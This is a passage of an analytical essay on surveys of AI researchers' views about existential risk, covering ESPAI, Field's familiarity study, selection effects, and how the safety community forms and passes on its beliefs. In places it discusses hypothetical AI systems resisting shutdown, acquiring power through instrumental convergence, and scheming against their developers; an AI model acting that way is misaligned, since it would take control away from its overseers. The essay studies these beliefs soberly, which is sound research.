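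He is right that the question on long-run effects starts from that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't, and their medians were the same or higher. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents got questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Some critics think researchers have no basis for such guesses. AI Impacts replies that people used to say nobody who works in AI is worried, and that even unreliable guesses are enough to show that this is false. That seems right, but showing that some researchers are worried is a much more modest use of the 5% than estimating the risk.

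Some bias in who took part surely remains. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. But academics and people in industry gave the same median extinction risk, and women were only about a tenth of either sample, so neither imbalance could change the overall result much.

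### Reactions to one argument

In one part of ESPAI, AI Impacts asked 1,322 respondents to read and judge an argument summarised by Stuart Russell in his essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*. The summary combines instrumental convergence, including a system's reason to acquire resources, with the point that people will find it very hard to specify everything they value. Russell argues that a system that optimises for only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values, as in the story of King Midas, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

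Among respondents, 41% called this a very important problem and 13% put it among the most important in the field, while only 14% thought it was unimportant or not a real problem. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

So most AI researchers will accept a version of the argument when someone presents it to them. We can't infer from this whether they had met it before or could have spotted its weakest step. Other answers suggest that many had not applied its conclusion to related questions. ESPAI asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent rated below an even chance. Someone who fully accepted Russell's point about resources would expect that trait in sufficiently capable systems.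 A researcher could consistently hold both views, for example by thinking that 2043 is too early, and the questions went to different random subsets of people. Still, Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim that researchers doubted most.

Researchers also had a low opinion of how well other people understand the subject. In ESPAI, 55% of 671 researchers said that people's concerns about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Grace and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Field concludes nearly the opposite, that the unworried researchers are the ones who don't know the relevant research.

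### What researchers say they know

Field's survey grew out of interviews that Vael Gates held with about 100 AI researchers in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Gates presented the researchers with standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their views. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers prefer technical writing on the subject by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the objections, and rewrote the nine most common as statements for a new group of researchers to agree or disagree with.

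Most of the people Field wrote to were authors at NeurIPS, one of the conferences that ESPAI covered. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some personal contacts, and fellows of the Cambridge programme that funded the work, who made up most of the safety researchers. Field reports 111 respondents, 9.3% of them safety researchers. But the occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers.

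Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from AI safety: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). In the table, the "knew a little" figures are what remains after subtracting the other two.

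| Concept | Had at most heard of it | Knew a little | Knew a fair amount or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

At least 37% of the experts in Field's study had heard of instrumental convergence, and the true share is probably a good deal higher. While 21% said they knew the concept at least fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term but knew nothing more. In the abstract, Field mistakenly writes that only 21% "had heard of" the concept.

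Even with the right numbers, a striking number of published AI researchers didn't know the name of a central idea in the debate. But researchers can understand an idea without knowing its name. One of Field's four machine learning concepts was empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Almost everyone who trains neural networks does some version of this, yet 43% of respondents had at most heard of the term. Similarly, a researcher might have thought hard about why an agent would resist being switched off without having come across the term "instrumental convergence".

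Some of Field's respondents may well have been in that position. About half (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Since only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, at least about 14% must have agreed without knowing the term. Their agreement doesn't show that they had the right explanation, because someone who expects machines to develop an animal fear of death would give the same answer as someone who has followed Russell's reasoning about the coffee.

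### Two clusters of belief

Field found that people who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People with the opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expect AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

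The pace of development that people wanted fitted the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI. Those who never wanted anyone to build it gave 1.8. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

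These correlations between statements don't show that researchers fall into two camps, since a smooth spread of opinion from relaxed to alarmed would produce the same correlations. At least a fifth of respondents must also have held views from both clusters, because 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two views are compatible. Someone who keeps hearing that the chance of catastrophe is 50% and thinks it is 3% should agree with both.

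Familiarity was only weakly related to these beliefs. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field also reports that 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% thought that AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others.

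Those comparisons are less solid than they sound. In a sample of 111, about 25 people knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is about four people. The 12-point difference for instrumental convergence is about three people. There were also many possible pairings of concepts and beliefs, and with twenty or so, we would expect about one to look statistically significant by chance. The eight safety researchers could also account for a good part of a correlation this weak, since they learn the terms for their job and nearly all of them are worried.

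Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. That could be true of some sceptics, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the others. A sceptic could use that to argue that concerned people don't understand how AI works, but the evidence for that would be just as weak.

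### An experiment with four texts

If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, reading a good argument might change some minds. To test this, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and collected their ratings of the nine statements before and after. One reading was an excerpt from the Russell essay that ESPAI had used. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning mostly about technologies other than AI. A third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario. The comparison text was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

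Participants rated Russell's excerpt as the most convincing. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are robust, and suggests that they may be defensive or find it hard to update. But the small sample is enough to explain the result. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text. When two groups of 22 rate a statement on a five-point scale, and their answers vary as much as they did here, the comparison will usually miss any difference smaller than about one point. Comparing each person's answers before and after helps somewhat, but five minutes' reading is unlikely to move the average researcher by close to a full point. The experiment rules out very large effects but provides little evidence about moderate ones.

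Most ESPAI respondents rated Russell's problem as at least very important. If Field's participants were similar, many already agreed with the excerpt before reading it, so it could not have changed their views much. A more useful experiment would have recorded whether each person had seen the argument before and analyzed those who hadn't separately.

### Why a top worry isn't a probability

A larger survey seems at first to contradict ESPAI. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, and included the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand and found that only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%)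 and impact on jobs (7.1%). Karanam concludes that researchers aren't mainly worried about human extinction.

That conclusion is fair, but the 3.4% for existential risk is easy to misread. The answers were spread across many topics. Even the most common topic appeared in only about one in nine answers, and existential risk wasn't far behind privacy (4.0%) or bias (4.5%). Alignment and control was a separate category, with another 4.0%, and there were smaller ones for advanced AI, safety in general and disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12%. The share of people with at least one of these worries is probably lower, because many answers counted under more than one topic (the percentages for all topics add up to about 137%).

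The survey has its own weaknesses. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts the response rate at 4% and says the team appears to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

But both results could be right even if both surveys had perfect samples. Suppose every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and was almost certain that AI would flood the internet with false information. ESPAI would report a median of 5%. The London team might find that nobody named extinction as their main worry, because people tend to name what is likely and already happening. ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities. Of the 1,345 who were asked about eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

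Conversely, a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 1% may worry about it more than anything else on the list, because it would be so much worse. A researcher's top worry and their p(doom) therefore can't be inferred from each other. It is a mistake to cite the 3% as evidence that researchers think extinction is very unlikely, or the 5% as evidence that they worry about it a great deal.

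The open format has one advantage here, which is that it records what researchers think of without prompting, whereas ESPAI showed every respondent the word "extinction". Few people brought up runaway AI on their own, which is consistent with the finding that only a tenth of ESPAI's respondents had a particular interest in the subject.

Researchers can also expect very powerful AI without accepting the rest of the argument. Tech Brew (2025), apparently describing the London survey, reported that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. In Carlsmith's terms, they accept something close to the first premise and seem to reject a later one.

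A more recent survey is an even less direct measure of what researchers know. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in early November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, but the questions were different, so the two figures don't establish a trend. Researchers can also want a slowdown for many reasons, including jobs, misuse and the concentration of power, so the new result doesn't show that most of them have worked through the argument about extinction, or even that they accept it.

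### Nobody has tested understanding

ESPAI, Field and the London team all asked people for opinions or for reports about themselves. None gave respondents a problem that only someone who understood the argument could solve.

The written comments that Field collected come closest to answering this question. Field asked what people considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to wipe out humanity, as in the films. Russell would agree that this is a misconception, since he says explicitly that consciousness isn't the concern, but it's unclear from the comment whether the respondent knows what the concern is. Another named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly". That respondent sounds worried, but it's unclear whether they could say what would stop someone from turning the AIs off.

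Other comments give reasons that can be debated. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. This objects to a specific step in the argument, the claim that AI systems may come to pursue goals. Another complained that the reading extended a trend line without asking where it would stop, and said the same method applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Both respondents seem to be sceptics who have engaged with the argument. But Field published only a selection of the comments, so we can't tell how common such engagement is among worried or unworried respondents.

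Gates's interviews would be better material because they record what researchers said just after hearing the standard arguments. Someone could grade the transcripts by checking whether each researcher restated the argument correctly before accepting or rejecting it, and whether any objections addressed claims the argument makes.

A survey could do something similar in a few minutes. Respondents would rate how well they know instrumental convergence, as in Field's survey, and then say whether the flight-booking assistant with the six o'clock deadline would resist shutdown at seven, and why. Some people who had never heard the term would answer correctly, and some who had ticked "know it well" would probably say that the assistant would resist because all AIs do.

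## Does knowing the arguments cause concern, or does concern lead people to the arguments?

Some surveys have found that researchers who know more about AI safety are more worried about AI risk. ESPAI respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% overall, and Field found weak correlations in the same direction. This may be a sign that the arguments are good, as worried people tend to think, but the same pattern could appear even if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind.

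### Four explanations

Ruth knows the safety literature and puts the risk at 10%. At least four things could explain why people like her are more worried than people who haven't read it.

- The arguments persuade people. Ruth started at 1%, read Carlsmith's report, looked for a serious flaw and couldn't find one.
- Worried people seek the arguments out. Ruth had been uneasy about clever machines since she was a teenager, and she read the report because it was about something she already feared.
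- Joining a community supplies both the vocabulary and the belief. Ruth took a fellowship at a safety organisation because the work looked interesting. A year later she used her colleagues' terms and had roughly their estimate.
- People who find the arguments weak stop reading. Nine of Ruth's classmates opened the same report, disliked the first chapter and closed it. They never learned the terms, so a survey would record them as unfamiliar with an argument they had in fact rejected.

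More than one of these can be true of the same person. Ruth might have been a little uneasy, read the report for that reason, and become more worried because of what it said.

### An example in which reading changes nobody

Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are already worried about AI. Half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others read the safety literature, and nobody changes their mind.

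| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the literature | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Didn't read it | 100 | 720 | 12% |

Reading had no effect on worry, but someone who saw only these results might conclude that it makes people more than four times as likely to worry.

Persuasion could produce the same table. Suppose that only 122 of the 1,000 people were worried at the start, and that 180 people picked at random read the literature. About 22 of those readers would already have been worried. If the literature convinced 78 of the other 158, there would again be 100 worried readers and 80 unworried ones. A larger survey would measure the share of worried people among readers (56%) and non-readers (12%) more precisely, but it still couldn't show whether worry led people to read or reading made them worried. The gaps in the real surveys are also much smaller than this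 one, so a mild difference in who reads or a small amount of persuasion would be enough to produce them.

### When the doubters leave

The economist Philip Trammell has described how losing doubters can mislead the people who stay. In his account, which Noosphere89 (2025) quotes in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who find the arguments weak leave. The rest raise their remaining objections and hear a second round. As this repeats, only people who found the early arguments plausible hear the later ones.

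Suppose 1,000 people start on an argument with five steps, and at each step 80% of those still following accept it and the rest give up. About 328 people reach the end, all of them convinced. Although about two-thirds of the people who started rejected the argument, those who finished can truthfully say that everyone who worked through the whole argument believes it. They can also say that most people who considered any one sceptic's objection rejected it, since 80% of those who reached the disputed step accepted it.

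This would happen whether or not the argument was sound, because the 672 who gave up might all have made mistakes. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who puts the risk at around 10%, made a similar point in a 2023 essay on why much higher estimates make him uneasy. The essay quotes a colleague who compares AI risk to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders usually seem to be winning the debate. But the colleague also remembers extensive online resources that rebutted creationists, and in that case the better-prepared side was right.

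In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon describes having suspected that clever people could argue convincingly for AI risk even if it wasn't real. Over four years Raemon read the critics' replies, found that they mostly missed the main points, and became more worried as a result. This is a reasonable way to learn from a debate, but it only tests the objections that people wrote down. Sempere's colleague expects that sceptics who left would give weak reasons if asked on the spot, but might have much better ones if they spent years working on the question.

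Another commenter compared the process to scam emails with an implausible opening, which drives off everyone except the people likely to pay. Similarly, a movement whose first claims put off most outsiders will hear fewer objections to its later claims, even if nobody planned this. A sceptic who is rude about the whole subject also hears fewer objections, because the people best able to correct the sceptic stop listening.

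### Learning the terms and the worry together

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the safety community has close-knit networks and shared jargon, and relies heavily on trust and reputation. A newcomer to such a community would tend to pick up the concepts and the level of concern from the same people.

Sempere has noticed that people often become more worried about AI risk after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives. He suspects that leaders there treat high estimates of the risk as the rational ones, which gives newcomers a social reason to agree. He also quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, who wrote after leaving that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people scared about AI risk. This is one person's account of one organisation,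 and Sempere doesn't assume that others did the same. People who move to the Bay Area also meet more engineers who build AI systems, so some newcomers may be responding to new evidence.

Knowing the literature doesn't determine how worried someone will be. In an older survey of people working on AI risk, discussed under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, gave an average of 70% on one question, while everyone else averaged about 19%. These figures are rough because only five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, but nearly all of the respondents must have known the standard arguments. MIRI may have hired people who already agreed with it, or its staff may have convinced one another, and we can't tell which from the survey.

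### What safety leaders believe

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the median answer from AI researchers in ESPAI.

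Some of that gap may come from the wording. ESPAI asked about disempowerment as severe as extinction, while several leaders pointed out that permanently losing control might not be as bad as extinction. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment.

The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already decided that these risks deserved their attention. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the poll as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who are already concerned, but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Another commenter noted that people who expect advanced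 AI to be far off are less likely to become safety leaders, and that people who worry mainly about present harms usually call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't have come. A third asked whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought.

Because of these objections, we can't infer from the 25% how reading the arguments would affect an ordinary researcher, though the figure itself could still be right. Almost everyone in the room had chosen the field, and people who had looked into it and left were mostly absent.

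### Every field selects its experts

A commenter under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared quoting surveys of safety researchers without a caveat to concluding that most philosophers are theists because most specialists in the philosophy of religion are. People who already believe in God have more reason to spend a career studying the arguments for his existence.

However, expertise and selection are hard to separate in any field. Few people who think global warming is a hoax will spend five years on a doctorate in climate science, so climate scientists are self-selected too. It would be silly to ignore them for that reason, because excluding everyone who is self-selected would leave only people who never cared enough to study the subject.

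Climate science and philosophy of religion differ in how much outsiders can check. A physicist who distrusts climate scientists can download the temperature records and redo the analysis. Philosophers of religion have nothing comparable to offer a doubter. In AI safety, outsiders can check the experiments but not the estimates of extinction risk, so the selection of people who were already concerned matters more for the estimates.

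### Unconcern has causes too

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares scepticism about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism, analyses its root causes and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. A sceptic could write a similar paper about the causes of worry about AI risk and how to reduce it. Neither paper would show who was right, because people can come to a true belief for bad reasons.

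Many AI researchers worked in a field where it was normal to be unworried about AI risk. One comment under *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* traces this to the "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Talk of human-level AI then became disreputable, like talk of imminent nuclear fusion. Another commenter, who had worked in the AI lab of a large technology company, found that mentioning the dangers of AGI was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues considered it distracting, and also rude because it implied that their work might be harmful. A student who joined such a lab could absorb its lack of concern without hearing any argument for it.

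In the example with 1,000 researchers, many of the 720 unworried people who hadn't read the literature might be like this. Their low concern is therefore not a judgement they reached by examining the arguments and rejecting them.

This default has probably weakened. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics saw the alignment community as fringe until quite recently, but AI safety has become very popular among computer science students. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

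Selection also affects the comparison groups. A researcher who comes to think that AI will probably kill everyone may move into safety work, which lowers the average concern among those who stay. Similarly, if worried generalist forecasters leave to work on AI risk, those who remain will be more sceptical on average than the original group.

Money and careers push people both toward and away from concern about AI risk. Safety researchers rely on worried funders, while a company may discourage its staff from describing the danger in public. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. Another former employee said policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting some projects.

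When the organisers of the 2026 summit asked leaders there which areas most needed significantly more resources, technical AI safety research came tenth out of fourteen. That doesn't fit the simplest explanation based on self-interest very well. But advocacy and policy work came near the top, and some of the attendees may have worked in those areas.

### A literature that cites itself

People who seek out the arguments will find a literature that the safety community and its funders have largely produced. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Epistemics (Part 1)* that this can distort what readers believe. Much of the work appears on blogs and forums or in reports from foundations. Independent reviewers often never see it, and those who do usually can't reject it. Authors also cite one another, which can create "a false sense of consensus". Funders may shift opinion unintentionally by rewarding work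 that makes sense to them.

Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued conferences that bring AI safety and AI ethics together, but felt that one such community still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

Safety researchers' practical answer to the complaint about journals is that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Machine learning researchers now read most important papers before any conference accepts them, and safety forums often provide quick, detailed criticism. This justifies rapid publication of experiments on new models more than it justifies skipping peer review for the general argument that AI systems will seek power, because that argument has changed much less from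 year to year and could have waited three months for a hostile reviewer.

Thorstad also thinks some authors rely on probabilities they haven't argued for. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he discusses the claim that existential risk is very high now but will later fall sharply and stay low. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell had written that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. Thorstad objects that a strong claim doesn't deserve a 1% probability until someone gives evidence for it.

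Yetter-Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the number only to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thought the true probability was negligible. That is a fair defence of his post. But if much of a literature consisted of posts like this, it would convince readers who started out sympathetic and give others little reason to change their minds. Familiarity with the arguments would then correlate with concern mainly because sympathetic readers were the ones who kept reading.

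### Studies that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn much more by following people over time or by deciding at random who reads what. The four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | If researchers follow newcomers | If researchers assign reading at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The arguments persuade | Estimates rise after people read | Estimates rise |
| Worried people seek them out | Worried people read more, but their estimates then stay the same | Little change |
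| A community supplies both | Estimates rise after people join, whatever they had read before | Little change from reading alone |
| Doubters stop reading | People who found the early steps weak quit | A large gap between finishers and quitters, but little change on average |

A study of newcomers could start with first-year doctoral students and ask them every six months what they had read, whom they worked with and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. It would have to keep track of students who lost interest, because if the unworried ones stopped answering, the study would have the same selection effect it was meant to measure.

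Field's experiment assigned readings at random, but the readings were too short, and the sample too small, to distinguish between the explanations. A better trial would pay people to spend perhaps twenty hours on the arguments, including Thorstad's objections, and pay a second group to study something unrelated. It would need about 330 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share of worried people from 12% to 20%. The researchers would have to count everyone they assigned to the reading, including those who gave up. A third group could do the same reading as part of a residential fellowship, which would help to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the people they lived with.

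MATS turns away most of its applicants, so it could run a cheaper version of that last comparison. It could admit some borderline candidates by lottery and survey the winners and losers a year later. The results would apply only to people who already wanted to work on AI safety, but the two groups would have started out equally keen.

The most direct way to look for missing doubters is to survey people who left. Researchers could contact those who dropped out of introductory courses or wrote only one safety paper, and ask which step of the argument they stopped believing. Many will have left for better pay or because they disliked the work. Those who left because they disagreed may give poor reasons on the spot, so it would be worth paying a few of them to spend several months working out their objections carefully.

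## From whom do researchers take their views on AI risk?

Omar can name the colleague who gave him his 10% estimate. Most people would find it harder to say where theirs came from, especially if they absorbed it over several years from friends, forums and co-workers. In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a collaborator, McCaffary, asked people to identify the sources of their estimates.

### A survey of forum users

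Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, report a survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Respondents listed whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about when advanced AI will arrive, and could name themselves.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, whose model Carlsmith drew on for his first premise. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Next came Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy; Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected advanced AI within a few years; and Yudkowsky. Respondents named each of these four at least about twice as often as anyone further down the list.

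Clarke and McCaffary also gave each source three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little but the same names stayed at the top, so their lead didn't depend on third choices.

Some of these sources rely on similar assumptions. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's model into one cluster, which they named after Open Philanthropy, and Yudkowsky and MIRI into another. Three of the five outside people respondents named most often are therefore in the same cluster. Someone who listed all three might feel that they had consulted three experts, when those experts mostly shared one line of reasoning. One commenter suspected that some of the less popular sources were also deferring to people in the main clusters, which would make the concentration even greater.

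Respondents gave little weight to Metaculus or to AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. The same commenter approved, because many researchers had given inconsistent answers in those surveys and forecasting isn't their job. But another commenter noted that Epoch AI had given more weight than these respondents did to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and less weight to Cotra.

The survey predates the release of ChatGPT by a month. Anyone who saw the advertisement could answer, and Clarke and McCaffary say that the sample probably doesn't represent even the forums' own users. Many respondents may not have been AI researchers. Respondents named their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one, or why.

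The question was also about timing, not risk. A person could take a date from Cotra but decide for themselves whether AI will be dangerous when it arrives, or do the reverse. Concern about AI is common on both forums, so the results provide little evidence about whom unworried researchers defer to. Many of them may defer to a supervisor or to LeCun.

### Claiming more independence than one has

The high count for "myself" surprised one commenter, who suggested that people with their own views were keener to fill in the survey, partly because "it's cool to say you have inside views" (the forums' usual term for independent impressions). If so, the survey's share of independent thinkers would be too high even if everyone answered honestly. Another commenter doubted that everyone had answered honestly and proposed the more cautious title "Who do people claim to defer to?" for the results. Anonymity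 may not make people more honest, since they also dislike admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own.

One respondent later doubted their own answer. They thought they had probably claimed an inside view, but in hindsight they had some confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, a rough, unsystematic weighting of other people's forecasts, and strong intuitions about AI progress. They had picked up those intuitions at least as much from the people around them as from evidence they had weighed themselves. They knew that Cotra expected advanced AI around 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo expected it in five to seven years, and those numbers had shaped their own. Yet they would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

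This is one person's recollection, so we can't infer from it how common the mistake is, but it shows how an honest person could make it. Finding fault with a forecast feels like independent thought. Suppose Ruth reads Cotra's model, decides that it underrates recent progress and moves the date from 2045 to 2040. She has done some real work and could explain the five-year change, but she still took the starting estimate of 2045 from Cotra.

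Clarke and McCaffary also point out that nobody has settled how long a person must examine an assumption before it counts as their own. Someone who spent an afternoon changing two inputs in Cotra's model could fairly answer either "myself" or "Cotra".

The same doubt applies to the four in ten ESPAI respondents who said they had thought about smarter-than-human machines "a lot" or "a great deal", whatever they concluded. A researcher who trained in a laboratory where everyone considered the subject silly may feel that he reached that view on his own. Asking people what number they had in mind before they heard anyone else's might be more revealing, and many would have to answer that they had none.

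### How newcomers meet the ideas

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how ideas circulate in the field as a whole. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at the community's forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other, because the community's writing attracts newcomers, some of whom go on to produce more of it.

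They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum posts on how to make them safer. By that point, one community has influenced the student's beliefs, choice of career and sources of further information. The example is plausible, but a study of this kind can show only that the route exists, not how many people took it.

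*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Effective altruism conferences came next with 12%, and Yudkowsky's writing got 11%. Bostrom's writing and that of Toby Ord, another philosopher who writes about existential risk, each got 4%.

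These figures are about careers, and someone can be worried about AI for years before a student group helps them find a job. They probably also exaggerate the importance of organised programmes, because some respondents came through organisations that run such programmes and all knew that a funder of those programmes was asking. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. People who went to a university group, heard the arguments and left unconvinced had no reason to be in the sample.

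The grantmaker also asked several people how they had come to the field, and their stories differ in whether concern about AI or contact with the community came first. Max Nadeau, who now works for the same funder, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important to handle it well. He didn't know anyone was working on this until he got to university, so he can't have got the concern from the community. Neel Nanda read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14 and found the forums through it. Years later he still thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A careers call that put him in touch with people in the field, followed by a year of internships, changed his plans.

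Adam Kaufman, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, believed from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed that he wouldn't live to see it. At Harvard he joined a reading group on AI safety, where he made most of his close friends. He grew more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved. He thinks he probably needed to be around smart people who were already convinced before he would seriously consider working on AI safety. He therefore describes both first-order evidence (the models' improvement) and higher-order evidence (his friends' views), and he may not be able to say how much each contributed.

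Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is more direct about the role of trust. He says that in his early days, the people already considering AI safety "were the kind of people I looked up to", and that they nudged him towards it because they thought it important. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker, also came to the subject through friends, but by arguing with them. To an outsider, both would look like students who joined a group and came to share its concerns.

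The grantmaker admits picking these stories partly to argue for more such programmes. They are still useful examples, because even a favourable selection includes people who openly describe deferring to others.

### Does a close community make the belief suspect?

A newcomer to AI safety may find that the people who teach, fund, hire and review them know one another well. Transformer lists many of these ties. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often live with and date other people in the field. To join the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to take on somebody he already knows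 than "a random person from the internet".

Each of these habits saves time, but together they make it easy to spend years in the field without having to persuade anyone who began by disagreeing. One group of critics, quoted in Transformer, sees this danger in research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. A small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and the critics fear that worried researchers will read too much into ambiguous results. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

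Defenders can reply that almost every scientist learns their subject from a small circle of teachers and colleagues. Because few people worked on AI safety for roughly its first decade, it isn't surprising that they know one another. Members of the community also disagree publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) "misguided", and blames it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. People within the community also ran the deference survey and wrote about having fooled themselves.

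These are good replies to the charge that the community is a cult, but they don't establish how much weight its members' agreement deserves. Researchers in a field can argue openly about which research to fund while almost all of them take the same high estimate of the risk for granted.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes, as a remedy, a code of conduct under which researchers would share their materials publicly, document their work and disclose attempts to find faults in it. Outsiders could then check claims for themselves, and researchers wouldn't have to change their social circles. This would help most with experiments. An estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction has no comparable materials to publish, although Carlsmith came fairly close by publishing a number for each premise.

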